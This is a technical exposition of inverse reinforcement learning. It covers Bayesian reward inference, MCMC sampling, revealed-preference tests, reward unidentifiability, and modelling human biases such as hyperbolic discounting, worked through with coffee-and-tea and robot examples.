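Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis represent the learner's initial beliefs with a prior over reward functions, $P(R)$, and a second prior, $P(\pi \mid R)$, over the policies that an agent with reward function $R$ might follow. The second prior lets the learner consider agents with the same reward function but different degrees of skill. In their main model the agent chooses actions by softmax, so once $R$ is fixed, only the inverse temperature $\eta$ can vary. They give $\eta$ a gamma prior, which covers all positive numbers. Other priors would also work, such as one on how far the agent's policy falls short of optimal.

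The probability of a record $D$ under a policy is the product of the probabilities of every action and every transition:

$$P(D \mid \pi) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, \tau(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The transition probabilities are the same under every hypothesis, so they cancel, which leaves

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, dP(\pi \mid R).$$

The integral averages over the policies that an agent with reward function $R$ might follow. If a woman slips on ice and lands at the door of a tea shop, her decision to walk that way may be evidence that she likes tea, but the slip is not.

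In the earlier example, a woman has a tea shop one step to her left and a coffee shop three steps to her right. Suppose tea is worth 1 to her, and the learner considers it equally likely that coffee is worth 1 or 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the coffee shop is worth 0.81 or 1.62, while walking to the tea shop is worth 1. Under a softmax choice rule with $\eta = 2$, she goes for coffee 41% of the time if it is worth 1 and 78% of the time if it is worth 2. Seeing her walk to the coffee shop once therefore raises the learner's probability that coffee is worth 2 from 50% to 66%, and seeing her do so three times raises it to 87%.

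The prior on policies matters when the learner doesn't know how reliable she is. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for $\eta = 2$ and $\eta = 10$. After three walks to the coffee, there is a 95% chance that coffee is worth 2 and a 65% chance that $\eta$ is 10. On the fourth day she goes for tea. Someone with $\eta = 10$ who valued coffee at 2 would do that about once in 500 days, so the learner mostly revises its estimate of her reliability. The probability that $\eta$ is 10 falls to 3%, while coffee still has a 72% chance of being worth 2. If the learner had fixed $\eta$ at 10 from the start, that chance would fall back to 51%, because the learner could account for the trip only by revising its estimate of the reward.

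### Sampling reward functions

With two candidate rewards, the learner can calculate these probabilities directly. A reward function with a separate number for every state and action leaves far too many candidates for that. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods in which a program moves at random between hypotheses and spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. Their basic sampler repeats four steps:

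1. Draw a new reward function and a new $\eta$ from the priors.
2. Solve the planning problem for that reward function, and turn the action values into a softmax policy.
3. Calculate the likelihood $L$, the probability of the observed actions under that policy.
4. Either move to the new hypothesis or stay at the current one, and record where the program is.

The program decides whether to move by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. If it wants samples from a density $f$ and draws its proposals from a density $g$, it moves from $x$ to $\tilde x$ with probability

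$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{f(\tilde x)/g(\tilde x)}{f(x)/g(x)}\right\}.$$

Here $f$ is the posterior, which is proportional to the likelihood times the prior density $p$, and $g$ is the prior itself. The prior cancels:

$$\frac{L(\tilde x)\,p(\tilde x)/p(\tilde x)}{L(x)\,p(x)/p(x)} = \frac{L(\tilde x)}{L(x)}.$$

After three walks to the coffee (with $\eta$ known to be 2), the program always accepts a move from a coffee value of 1 to a value of 2. It accepts the reverse move only 14% of the time, because three such walks are about one-seventh as likely if coffee is worth 1 as if it is worth 2. Since it proposes each value half the time, it spends 87% of its time at 2, which matches the posterior probability of that value.

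The algorithm in the published paper doesn't match this derivation. It divides the likelihood by the prior density before taking the ratio, which undoes the effect of drawing proposals from the prior. A program that followed it would sample in proportion to the likelihood alone. Suppose the learner had initially given a coffee value of 2 only a 10% chance. After three walks the correct probability is 44%, but the printed formula would still give 87%. An earlier draft by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis correctly uses the likelihood without dividing by the prior, although it prints "max" where the rule needs "min". Dividing by the prior would have made little difference to their experiments even if their program did this, because they used a uniform prior on rewards. Only the prior on $\eta$, which favours small values, would have dropped out.

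Their other sampler also samples the rewards the agent received. It alternates between drawing a sequence of rewards that fits the current reward function and proposing a new reward function that fits the sequence. In their experiments, every reward was 0 or 1 and the reward function gave the probability of a 1, so the program could update its distribution over reward functions by counting successes and failures. This sampler is useful for estimating how well each step went for the agent, but it requires a strong assumption about how rewards vary from one occasion to the next.

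### An earlier Bayesian method

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir replaced the search for one reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions. They emphasise that the prior can encode knowledge about the rewards, favouring values near zero if most states bring no reward, or values near the extremes if a few states are goals. In simulated adventure games, where neighbouring situations tend to have similar rewards, a prior that encoded this similarity gave better estimates than priors that treated each state separately.

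Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case. When the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, their algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that peaks sharply at zero. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, since very different reward functions may be nearly as probable as the best one. They also prove that the policy that is optimal for this mean has the smallest expected loss. After three walks, for example, the mean value of coffee is 1.87, or 1.52 after discounting, which is more than the 1 for tea, so an assistant should fetch coffee.

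Their model of choice differs from that of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis in one important respect. They take the likelihood to be

$$P(D \mid R) \propto \exp\Big(\eta \sum_t Q(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

and treat the constant of proportionality as the same for every reward function. Under softmax choice it isn't, because the denominator adds up the exponentials for all the available actions, and these change with the rewards. Without the denominator, one walk to the coffee raises the probability that it is worth 2 to 83% instead of 66%. A walk to the tea leaves the probability at 50%, because tea has the same value under both hypotheses, whereas the full softmax formula lowers it to 27%. The shortened formula credits a reward function for making the chosen action good, even if it makes the rejected action just as good. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call this choice ad hoc and consider it probably the weakest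 point of the method.

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, needs less computation than drawing every proposal from the prior. It moves between neighbouring points on a grid of reward functions. A small change in the rewards seldom changes the best policy by much, so the sampler can usually update its previous policy in a few steps. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead samples action values and calculates the rewards from them, which is much easier than planning from rewards to action values. Its method scales better than PolicyWalk and also works in continuous state spaces.

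### Doing better than the demonstrator

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested five methods: their two samplers, Ng and Russell's linear program, a version of Ramachandran and Amir's method, and MWAL, a game-theoretic method by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire that guards against the worst case. In one set of tasks, each of four actions led at random to one of about a quarter of the states. The other tasks were random mazes, in which a move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square. A simulated demonstrator chose actions by softmax, and every method received the same record of its behaviour. The researchers used the demonstrator's true rewards to measure how much value each method's policy lost compared with the best possible policy, and averaged the losses over 100 runs.

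The basic sampler's policy beat the demonstrator's policy in every setting, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. The sampler that also guessed the received rewards did so less consistently. The three older methods did not beat the demonstrator on average. MWAL stayed close to the demonstrator's performance, while the linear program and Ramachandran and Amir's method were often much worse. Longer demonstrations helped the two samplers more than the older methods. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report the results only in graphs, so the exact differences are hard to determine.

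The test also suited the samplers because the demonstrator made exactly the kind of errors their model assumes, and the true rewards came from the kind of distribution they used as a prior. But the linear program had to treat an estimate of this imperfect policy as optimal.

The result for Ramachandran and Amir's method is harder to interpret. In their own tests, on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, it clearly outperformed Ng and Russell's algorithm. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis ran it with a different sampler, starting from the linear program's solution, and it improved on that solution only slightly. They attribute this to a restrictive prior, but the missing denominator may have contributed as much.

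A learner can outperform the only agent it has watched because a reward function separates what the agent wants from how well the agent acts. If coffee is worth 2 to the woman and $\eta$ is 2, she goes for coffee on 78% of days, and her walks are worth $0.78 \times 1.62 + 0.22 \times 1 = 1.48$ on average. A learner that has watched her for long enough infers that coffee is the better choice and treats the tea days as mistakes. It fetches coffee every day, so its walks are worth 1.62 each.

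The learner doesn't need to know her rewards exactly to do this. She would also choose coffee on 78% of days if it were worth about 1.62 and $\eta$ were 4, and the best plan would be the same. In a maze, the learner can also correct a mistake in a square that the agent visited only once, because the agent's behaviour in other squares is evidence about the same rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that the guarantees of maximum entropy IRL make the learner unlikely to do much worse than the demonstrator, but also unlikely to do much better.

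The learner improves on the woman's own choices only if it is right about which of them were mistakes. Otherwise, an apparent improvement can leave her worse off. If coffee is worth 1 to her, her own walks are worth 0.92 on average, and an assistant that fetches coffee every day reduces that average to 0.81. The assistant can also leave her worse off if private shocks, rather than mistakes, explain her tea days.

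### Testing whether any utility function fits

A Bayesian learner of this kind always returns an answer. If it watched someone who chose every turn by tossing a coin, it would still produce a distribution over reward functions, probably with a low $\eta$. Economists have a tradition of checking first whether any utility function could explain a person's choices. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first, an idea known as revealed preference.

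Suppose a coffee costs 1 pound and a tea costs 2 one week, and a woman spends 10 pounds on 2 coffees and 4 teas. She could have bought 4 coffees and 2 teas for 8 pounds, so she prefers the bundle with more tea. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends 10 pounds on 4 coffees and 2 teas, though the earlier bundle would have cost 8. Now she prefers the bundle with more coffee. No fixed utility function that increases with the amount of each drink can explain both purchases.

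In 1967, Sydney Afriat gave a general test for any finite list of purchases. If someone buys bundle $x_i$ at prices $p_i$, a suitable utility function exists if and only if there are numbers $u_i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ such that

$$u_i - u_j \le \lambda_j\, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j) \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility of bundle $i$, and $\lambda_j$ is the value of an extra pound in week $j$. In the example, the inequalities require each bundle to have a lower utility than the other. Like Ng and Russell's inequalities, Afriat's usually have many solutions when they have any. Unlike softmax choice, they don't allow for error, so one careless purchase can make a person fail the test.

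Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a Bayesian form of revealed preference to agents that gather evidence before they act. One of their examples is a viewer on a film website who looks at a thumbnail and then clicks or moves on. The learner observes the true situation (say, whether the film would suit the viewer) and the viewer's final action, but not what she noticed or how long she looked. Most IRL methods would need that information.

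The learner observes the agent in at least two environments where decisions have different costs, and looks for costs under which two conditions hold. Within each environment, the agent could not have done better by systematically replacing one final action with another. Across environments, it could not have done better overall by swapping its decision strategies between them. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy show that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the agent's strategy in each environment to be at least as good there as the strategies it used elsewhere. This is a limited form of optimality, because the learner can't compare these strategies with ones the agent never used.

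Even with unlimited data, the method returns a set of possible costs, which shrinks as the learner observes more environments. Costs that are the same for every action meet both conditions whatever the agent does, just as the all-zero reward satisfied Ng and Russell's inequalities. The test therefore needs a further restriction, such as requiring that correct decisions cost nothing and errors cost something. In a problem of this kind, where an agent collects evidence until it can choose between hypotheses, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy picked one estimate from the set and recovered the costs of errors with up to 95% accuracy.

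### Learning prior preferences from an expert

Active inference offers another way to do IRL, which is to infer an expert's prior preferences. The agent on the frozen lake learned its preferences by counting the outcomes it met. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, have an agent learn them from the outcomes that an expert met. A neural network learns to predict the expert's next observation from the current one, and the agent uses that prediction as its preference. The reward for a step is

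$$r_t = \ln P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t) + \text{information gain}.$$

Shin and colleagues show that, with this reward, expected free energy behaves like a negative action value, so the agent can use standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The agent needs only the expert's observations, not the expert's actions, to learn the preference.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks, with 5,000 pairs of successive observations from an expert and 50 runs for each setting. In MountainCar, a weak car must first drive away from the goal to gather enough speed to climb a hill. A fixed preference for being near the goal discourages this detour, while a preference learned from the expert includes it. They report that the learned preference worked better than the fixed one, especially in this task, where an agent with the fixed preference hardly learned. The labels in their discussion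 don't match those in their list of settings, so the finer comparisons are uncertain. The information gain term made little difference.

The learned preferences also gave better results than maximum entropy IRL on MountainCar and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. However, the maximum entropy method had to divide these continuous tasks into discrete states. Copying the expert's actions did about as well as the new method on MountainCar and better on CartPole. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were simple and that learning was unstable.

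They also say that their approach avoids IRL's problem of having many solutions. It produces a single answer, but only by assuming that the expert prefers whatever usually comes next. At the woman's starting point, the next observation is an empty stretch of pavement on 78% of days and the tea shop on 22%. The learned preference is $\ln 0.78 = -0.25$ for the pavement and $\ln 0.22 = -1.5$ for the tea, so an empty pavement has a higher reward than a drink she likes. The difference between these numbers reflects the long-run value of walking towards the coffee. If the coffee shop closed, an agent with this preference would still be drawn to the pavement. In this respect the method is closer to copying than to learning a reward function that still applies after the environment changes.

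### Answers, demonstrations and corrections as choices

Jeon and colleagues extend the connection between answers and demonstrations to many other kinds of behaviour. They treat each one as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, and they add a grounding function $\psi$, which translates an option into behaviour of the robot. The person chooses by softmax:

$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp(\eta\, R(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\eta\, R(\psi(c')))},$$

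where $R(\psi(c))$ is the total reward of the behaviour that the option stands for. For a comparison, $C$ contains the two clips, and for a demonstration, every possible path. When the person pushes a robot's arm aside, it contains every push she could have given, and the grounding function bends the robot's planned path smoothly through the new position.

Instructions fit the same pattern. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but if the person had wanted that, she would have said so. The robot can rule out this reading by considering what else she could have said. Rewards and punishments have to be interpreted differently, because people tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it. A punishment then means that the robot did worse than expected, even if what it did was useful. Jeon and colleagues also include evidence that people give unintentionally.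 For example, an untrodden carpet next to a worn path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet.

What the learner can infer from a choice depends on the options the person had. If both clips in a comparison end at the goal, the answer contains no information about how much the person values reaching it. A demonstration that ends at the goal does contain this information, because the person could have stopped somewhere else. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later, when the learner had only details left to settle. Since every kind of feedback has a likelihood of the same form, a learner can combine different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that the choices are independent given the reward function.

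A wrong guess about the options changes the result. The 66% figure after one walk to the coffee came from treating the walk as a single choice between two shops. If the woman decides at each of the three steps whether to carry on or turn back, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's model assumes, the probability that coffee is worth 2 rises to 74% after the same walk. The options enter the softmax formula through its denominator. Jeon and colleagues count Ramachandran and Amir's method as an exact instance of their own formula, but this is true only if the denominator can vary with the reward function.

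Preference elicitation and IRL can therefore share a prior, a model of choice and Bayes' rule. They still differ in what the learner sees and how much it controls:

| | Preference elicitation | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Answers about gambles, pairs of options or clips | Sequences of states and actions |
| Control over the data | The learner chooses the questions and when to stop | The agent and its environment determine what the learner sees |
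| Main assumptions | The person already has preferences and answers according to them, apart from random errors | The agent plans well or errs in a known way, and the learner knows the environment and the agent's options |
| Output | A recommended decision, or a distribution over utility functions | A reward function or a distribution over reward functions, and a policy based on it |
| Typical failure | The wording of a question shapes the answer, and the learner takes the result for a stable preference | The learner misjudges how the agent plans or what options it had, and takes a mistake or a constraint for a preference |

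## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

A learner that knows an agent's choice probabilities exactly may still not know its reward function. Several reward functions can produce the same behaviour, even when the learner knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. If the learner has to guess how the agent chooses, even more reward functions could fit, because a skilled agent with one goal can behave just like an unskilled agent with another.

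### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose an agent moves from one place to another. It may like the second place, or it may dislike the first. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to introduce the ambiguity. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

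$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays for it on leaving. Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Provided any final state has a potential of zero, every path from $s_0$ changes in value by the same amount, so $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and the best action stays the same. Under softmax choice, the choice probabilities also stay the same, because the factor $\exp(-\eta\,\Phi(s))$ cancels from the numerator and denominator.

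Suppose a robot has to carry a mug from a table to a cabinet in another room. It receives a reward of 1 for the step that puts the mug in the cabinet, and its discount factor is 0.9. The front route takes one step to the hall and another to the cabinet, so it is worth 0.9. The back route takes three steps and is worth 0.81. Now suppose the hall has a potential of 2 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The step into the hall earns $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, and the step from the hall to the cabinet earns $1 - 2 = -1$. The front route is still worth $1.8 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0.9$ and the back route 0.81, so the robot takes the front route under both rewards.

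Then the front door jams, so pushing it no longer moves the robot. Under the original reward, pushing earns nothing and the robot should go the back way. But a learner that had stored the other reward as a table indexed by state and action would still assign 1.8 to taking the front door. A robot with that reward would push at the jammed door forever, for a total discounted reward of $1.8/(1-0.9) = 18$.

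The table causes this problem because it includes the potential of the state the action used to lead to. If the learner instead recalculated the reward from the state the robot actually reaches, a failed push would earn nothing and the robot would go the back way. The proof above holds for any transition probabilities, so rewards of the form $r'(s,a,s')$ agree in every environment with the same discount factor. However, many IRL methods learn rewards of the form $r(s,a)$.

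For softmax choice with $\eta = 1$, Shehab and colleagues give a formula for every reward that leads to a given policy. In an environment where nothing changes over time, it becomes

$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The learner can choose any number for each $V(s)$ and obtain a reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly. On a grid with 100 squares and five actions, the reward function has 500 unknown numbers. Behaviour in effect fixes 400 of them and leaves 100 free.

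Economists often remove this freedom by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang traces this approach to work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. A researcher studying shoppers might set the reward for buying nothing to zero. The formula then gives one equation for each unknown $V(s)$, and the equations have a single solution. But if buying nothing is a relief for some shoppers and a hardship for others, the assumed zero is wrong, and the error carries over to the estimated rewards for everything they do buy.

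### Changing the environment

A learner can also observe the same agent in other environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study agents that choose optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state. They show that no experiment can rule out the all-zero reward or determine the rewards' zero point and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a utility function. But a learner that assumes the reward is not all-zero can resolve all the remaining ambiguity by observing the agent in the right environments.

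In one example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also like a square $y$ that it passes on the way. The learner can put up walls so that $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ only 4. If the agent then settles at $y$, and its discount factor is 0.9, $y$ must be worth at least $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ as much as $x$.

Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to build any environment needs very few of them:

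1. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst.
2. For each remaining state, it lets the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. It adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent.

The second step is a standard gamble in which the learner changes where actions lead instead of asking questions. The learner can test all the states at once, so about 20 experiments are enough to find 100 rewards to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it has to see the agent's complete policy in each experiment, and real experimenters can rarely make an action lead wherever they like.

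Amin and Singh tested a learner that could only place walls on a 10 by 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They also ran Ng and Russell's linear program on single mazes, trying many combinations of maze and program setting. Even the best combination gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They also prove that a learner needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy if it always picks the environment that would rule out the most candidate rewards under the least informative response.

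For softmax agents, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. The mug robot shows why a second discount factor helps. If it chooses between the two routes by softmax with $\eta = 1$, it takes the front door 52% of the time under either reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would take that door 56% of the time under the original reward and 74% under the other. In practice, it is hard to find a person whose patience has changed by a known amount while her preferences stayed the same.

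Other agents can also be part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds by softmax, such as a ranger and a poacher. Suppose the ranger patrols a site half the time. A poacher who gains 4 when the site is unguarded and loses 2 when he is caught expects a payoff of $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. So does a poacher who gains 2 and doesn't mind being caught. The ranger cannot distinguish them by repeating the same patrols. She can if she guards the site 90% of the time, because the first poacher then expects $-1.4$ and the second expects 0.2.

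Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games a leader who never varies her policy cannot be sure of finding a nearly optimal one, even with unlimited observations. If she varies her policy suitably, her loss after $K$ interactions is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

### Acting on a set of rewards

Often the learner has data from only one environment and must act in another. It can keep the feasible set, meaning every reward that fits the behaviour, but it still has to choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that picking an arbitrary member is too optimistic. Planning for the worst member can be too cautious and is hard to compute. They recommend planning for the average of the set.

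An average requires a prior. The usual one treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, and Lazzati and Metelli object to it. Suppose a person can turn into a street with one bakery or a street with two, and the learner has no data on her tastes. If each bakery's reward is drawn independently from this prior and discounting is ignored, the probability that she chooses the second street is two thirds. Lazzati and Metelli instead use a prior under which every policy is equally likely before any data. This removes what they consider a bias, but the original prediction seems reasonable, since the street with two bakeries is more likely to contain her favourite.

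If the agent chooses optimally, then in each state it visits, the average of these rewards is 1 for the action it takes and 0 for every other action. For maximum causal entropy IRL, the average reward is $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is the formula above with every $V(s)$ set to zero. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the average reward in the original environment produces a policy that is optimal for the agent's true reward, if the learner has the right model of how the agent chooses.

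The learner also needs little data. If an optimal agent visits 20 states and each appears in at least a tenth of its demonstrations, 60 sufficiently long demonstrations are enough to recover the average exactly with 95% confidence.

But these rewards depend on the agent's actions, not on what the actions achieve. In simulations, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls on a 10 by 10 grid, so that the action for "right" moved the agent left. The resulting policy still tried to repeat the expert's original actions. A robot with this reward would also keep pushing at the jammed front door, because that is what the expert did at the table. Averaging gives the learner a principled way to choose a reward when it knows nothing else, but it loses much of the advantage a reward function was supposed to have over copying the expert.

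A learner can also reduce the feasible set by watching more people, even if none of them performs well. In Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues' *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the learner is given an upper bound on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their bound. If the bounds are correct, new demonstrators can shrink the set but never exclude the true reward.

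Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards lead to nearly the right behaviour if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. These rewards can also lead to nearly the right behaviour when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if the demonstrators together reveal enough about the different parts of the task.

One test of this used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the amount that the truly optimal behaviour appeared to lose under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum entropy method that pooled the same data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the demonstrators' shared mistakes as evidence of what they wanted. In a separate test with a language model, each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools. With all five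 demonstrators, the learned reward preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one about 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32% across the different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than chance.

These results depend on bounds that the learner usually doesn't know. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them while checking performance. But a bound that is too tight could exclude the true reward, and checking performance requires some independent idea of what counts as good. The learner must also choose among the remaining rewards, which still include a constant reward. Kim and colleagues assume that another policy is much worse than the demonstrators' and choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over it.

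### Rational and anti-rational agents

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that a learner needs assumptions like the seemingly obvious one that demonstrators are better than some baseline. The paper separates an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner, the procedure that turns $R$ into a policy. The learner observes only the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same one.

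In the most extreme case, one planner always chooses the best action for $R$ and another always chooses the worst action for $-R$. The two agents do exactly the same things. The same is true of softmax choice, since

$$\exp\left(\eta\,Q(s,a)\right) = \exp\left((-\eta)\,(-Q(s,a))\right).$$

The woman in the earlier example walks to a coffee shop on 78% of days, although a tea shop is closer. The model predicts this behaviour if the walk to the coffee is worth 1.62, the walk to the tea is worth 1 and $\eta$ is 2. It predicts the same behaviour if the walks are worth −1.62 and −1 and $\eta$ is −2, in which case she dislikes coffee more than tea but usually chooses it anyway. Moving the shops wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour wherever the shops are. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would try to keep her away from coffee.

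More data can't change the relative probability of two such explanations. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. Someone who only wants predictions can use either theory, but the difference matters a great deal to an assistant, because the two explanations of the woman's walks call for opposite actions.

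Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true one. The anti-rational explanation differs from the rational one only by two minus signs, so it is hardly more complicated. Another explanation is that the agent plans perfectly and its reward is 1 for whatever it does and 0 for everything else. This may be simpler than the true explanation, which has to describe a person's wants and also her habits, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot separate the true combination of planner and reward from others that would lead to high regret. They conclude that the learner needs "normative" assumptions, which it cannot derive from observation alone.

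The assumptions can be weak, though. Suppose the learner assumes only that the woman's walks are worth, on average, at most 0.2 less than the best she could do. If she likes coffee, her average is 1.48 and the best is 1.62, a shortfall of 0.14. If she dislikes it, her average is −1.48 and the best is −1, a shortfall of 0.48. The bound therefore rules out the anti-rational explanation without requiring her to be perfectly rational. It doesn't rule out the explanation that she wants whatever she does, because then there is no shortfall. The learner could exclude that explanation by assuming that her reward depends only on which drink she gets.

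Most people would accept both assumptions about a woman buying a drink. They are harder to justify for someone with an addiction, where the learner needs to find out the size and direction of the mistakes.

The learner could also ask her which she prefers, but her answer is behaviour too. An agent who is anti-rational in speech as well as in action would say "coffee" while preferring tea. The answer helps only if the learner assumes that people describe their wants more reliably than they act on them. This assumption can be very useful when, for example, someone smokes every day but says she wishes she could quit. A learner that gives some weight to her words can infer that smoking is a mistake, which it could not infer from her smoking alone.

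### Models that are slightly wrong

In practice, a learner's model of choice is usually roughly right. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed how wrong the standard models can be before they lead to false conclusions about the reward. They found that a mistaken inverse temperature $\eta$ can be harmless. In maximum causal entropy IRL, for example, behaviour depends only on the product of $\eta$ and the reward. A learner that assumes $\eta = 1$ when the true value is 2 infers rewards twice as large, which doesn't change the ranking of policies by expected return.

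A mistaken discount factor can reverse that ranking. Suppose coffee is worth 1.1 to the woman, tea is worth 1, and her discount factor is 0.9. Coffee arrives on the third step, so its discounted value is only $0.81 \times 1.1 = 0.89$, and she usually goes for tea. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer from the same behaviour that coffee is worth $0.89/0.98 = 0.91$, and more data would only make it more confident in this wrong value. It would then bring her tea when both drinks were equally close, although she prefers coffee.

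### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds specific human errors into the model instead of treating every mistake as random. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. This can reverse a person's preferences as time passes. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, a person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days, worth 3.44 now, to 100 dollars in 30 days, worth 3.23. On day 30, the same person prefers the 100 dollars, now worth 100, to 110 dollars the next day, worth 55.

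Now suppose someone passes a donut shop after three steps on the way to a vegetarian café, which is five steps from the start. Donuts are worth 5 to her and the café is worth 10. At the start, again with $k = 1$, the café is worth $10/6 = 1.67$ and the donuts $5/4 = 1.25$, so she sets out for the café. At the donut shop's door, the donuts are worth 5 and the café, now two steps away, is worth only 3.3. A naive agent, who doesn't foresee this change, goes in. A sophisticated agent foresees it and might take a six-step route that avoids the shop, since the café is still worth $10/7 = 1.43$ to her at the start.

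A learner that expected only random errors might wrongly conclude that the naive agent likes donuts best and that the sophisticated agent enjoys long walks. In the example that Evans and colleagues use, another branch of the donut shop is closer to the start, and someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone there. Their program considers utilities, beliefs, discounting and random noise together. From the naive agent's walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she gave in to temptation. If she gave in, she must value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them.

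The learner also has to consider what the agent believes. The sophisticated agent's longer route passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have taken that route to avoid the donuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. There would be more possible explanations if she were still learning her way around. Each kind of error added to the model makes it more realistic but gives the learner more explanations to choose between.

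Even a few observations can sometimes favour one explanation. In another example, an agent chose the donut shop on two occasions out of three. Evans and colleagues report that their program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The program's estimate rises if it starts with a lower probability of very noisy choices, but 59% is far from certain, so an assistant would still do well to ask the person before ordering.

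To check whether these inferences were sensible, the researchers asked 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice to explain similar walks. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it, much as the program did. The agents were fictional, so there were no real preferences to recover. The experiment shows that the program's assumptions about human weakness match people's. People's assumptions could supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs, although people may make similar mistakes about each other.

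### What uncertain decisions reveal

An agent's uncertainty can also help the learner. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies inverse decision theory, in which the learner watches someone make separate yes-or-no decisions and infers how bad they consider each kind of mistake. The main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack.

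Let $c$, a number between 0 and 1, be the cost of treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack. Let $1-c$ be the cost of failing to treat one who is. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, the expected cost of treating is $c(1-q)$ and the expected cost of not treating is $(1-c)q$. The doctor should treat when

$$c(1-q) \le (1-c)q, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad q \ge c.$$

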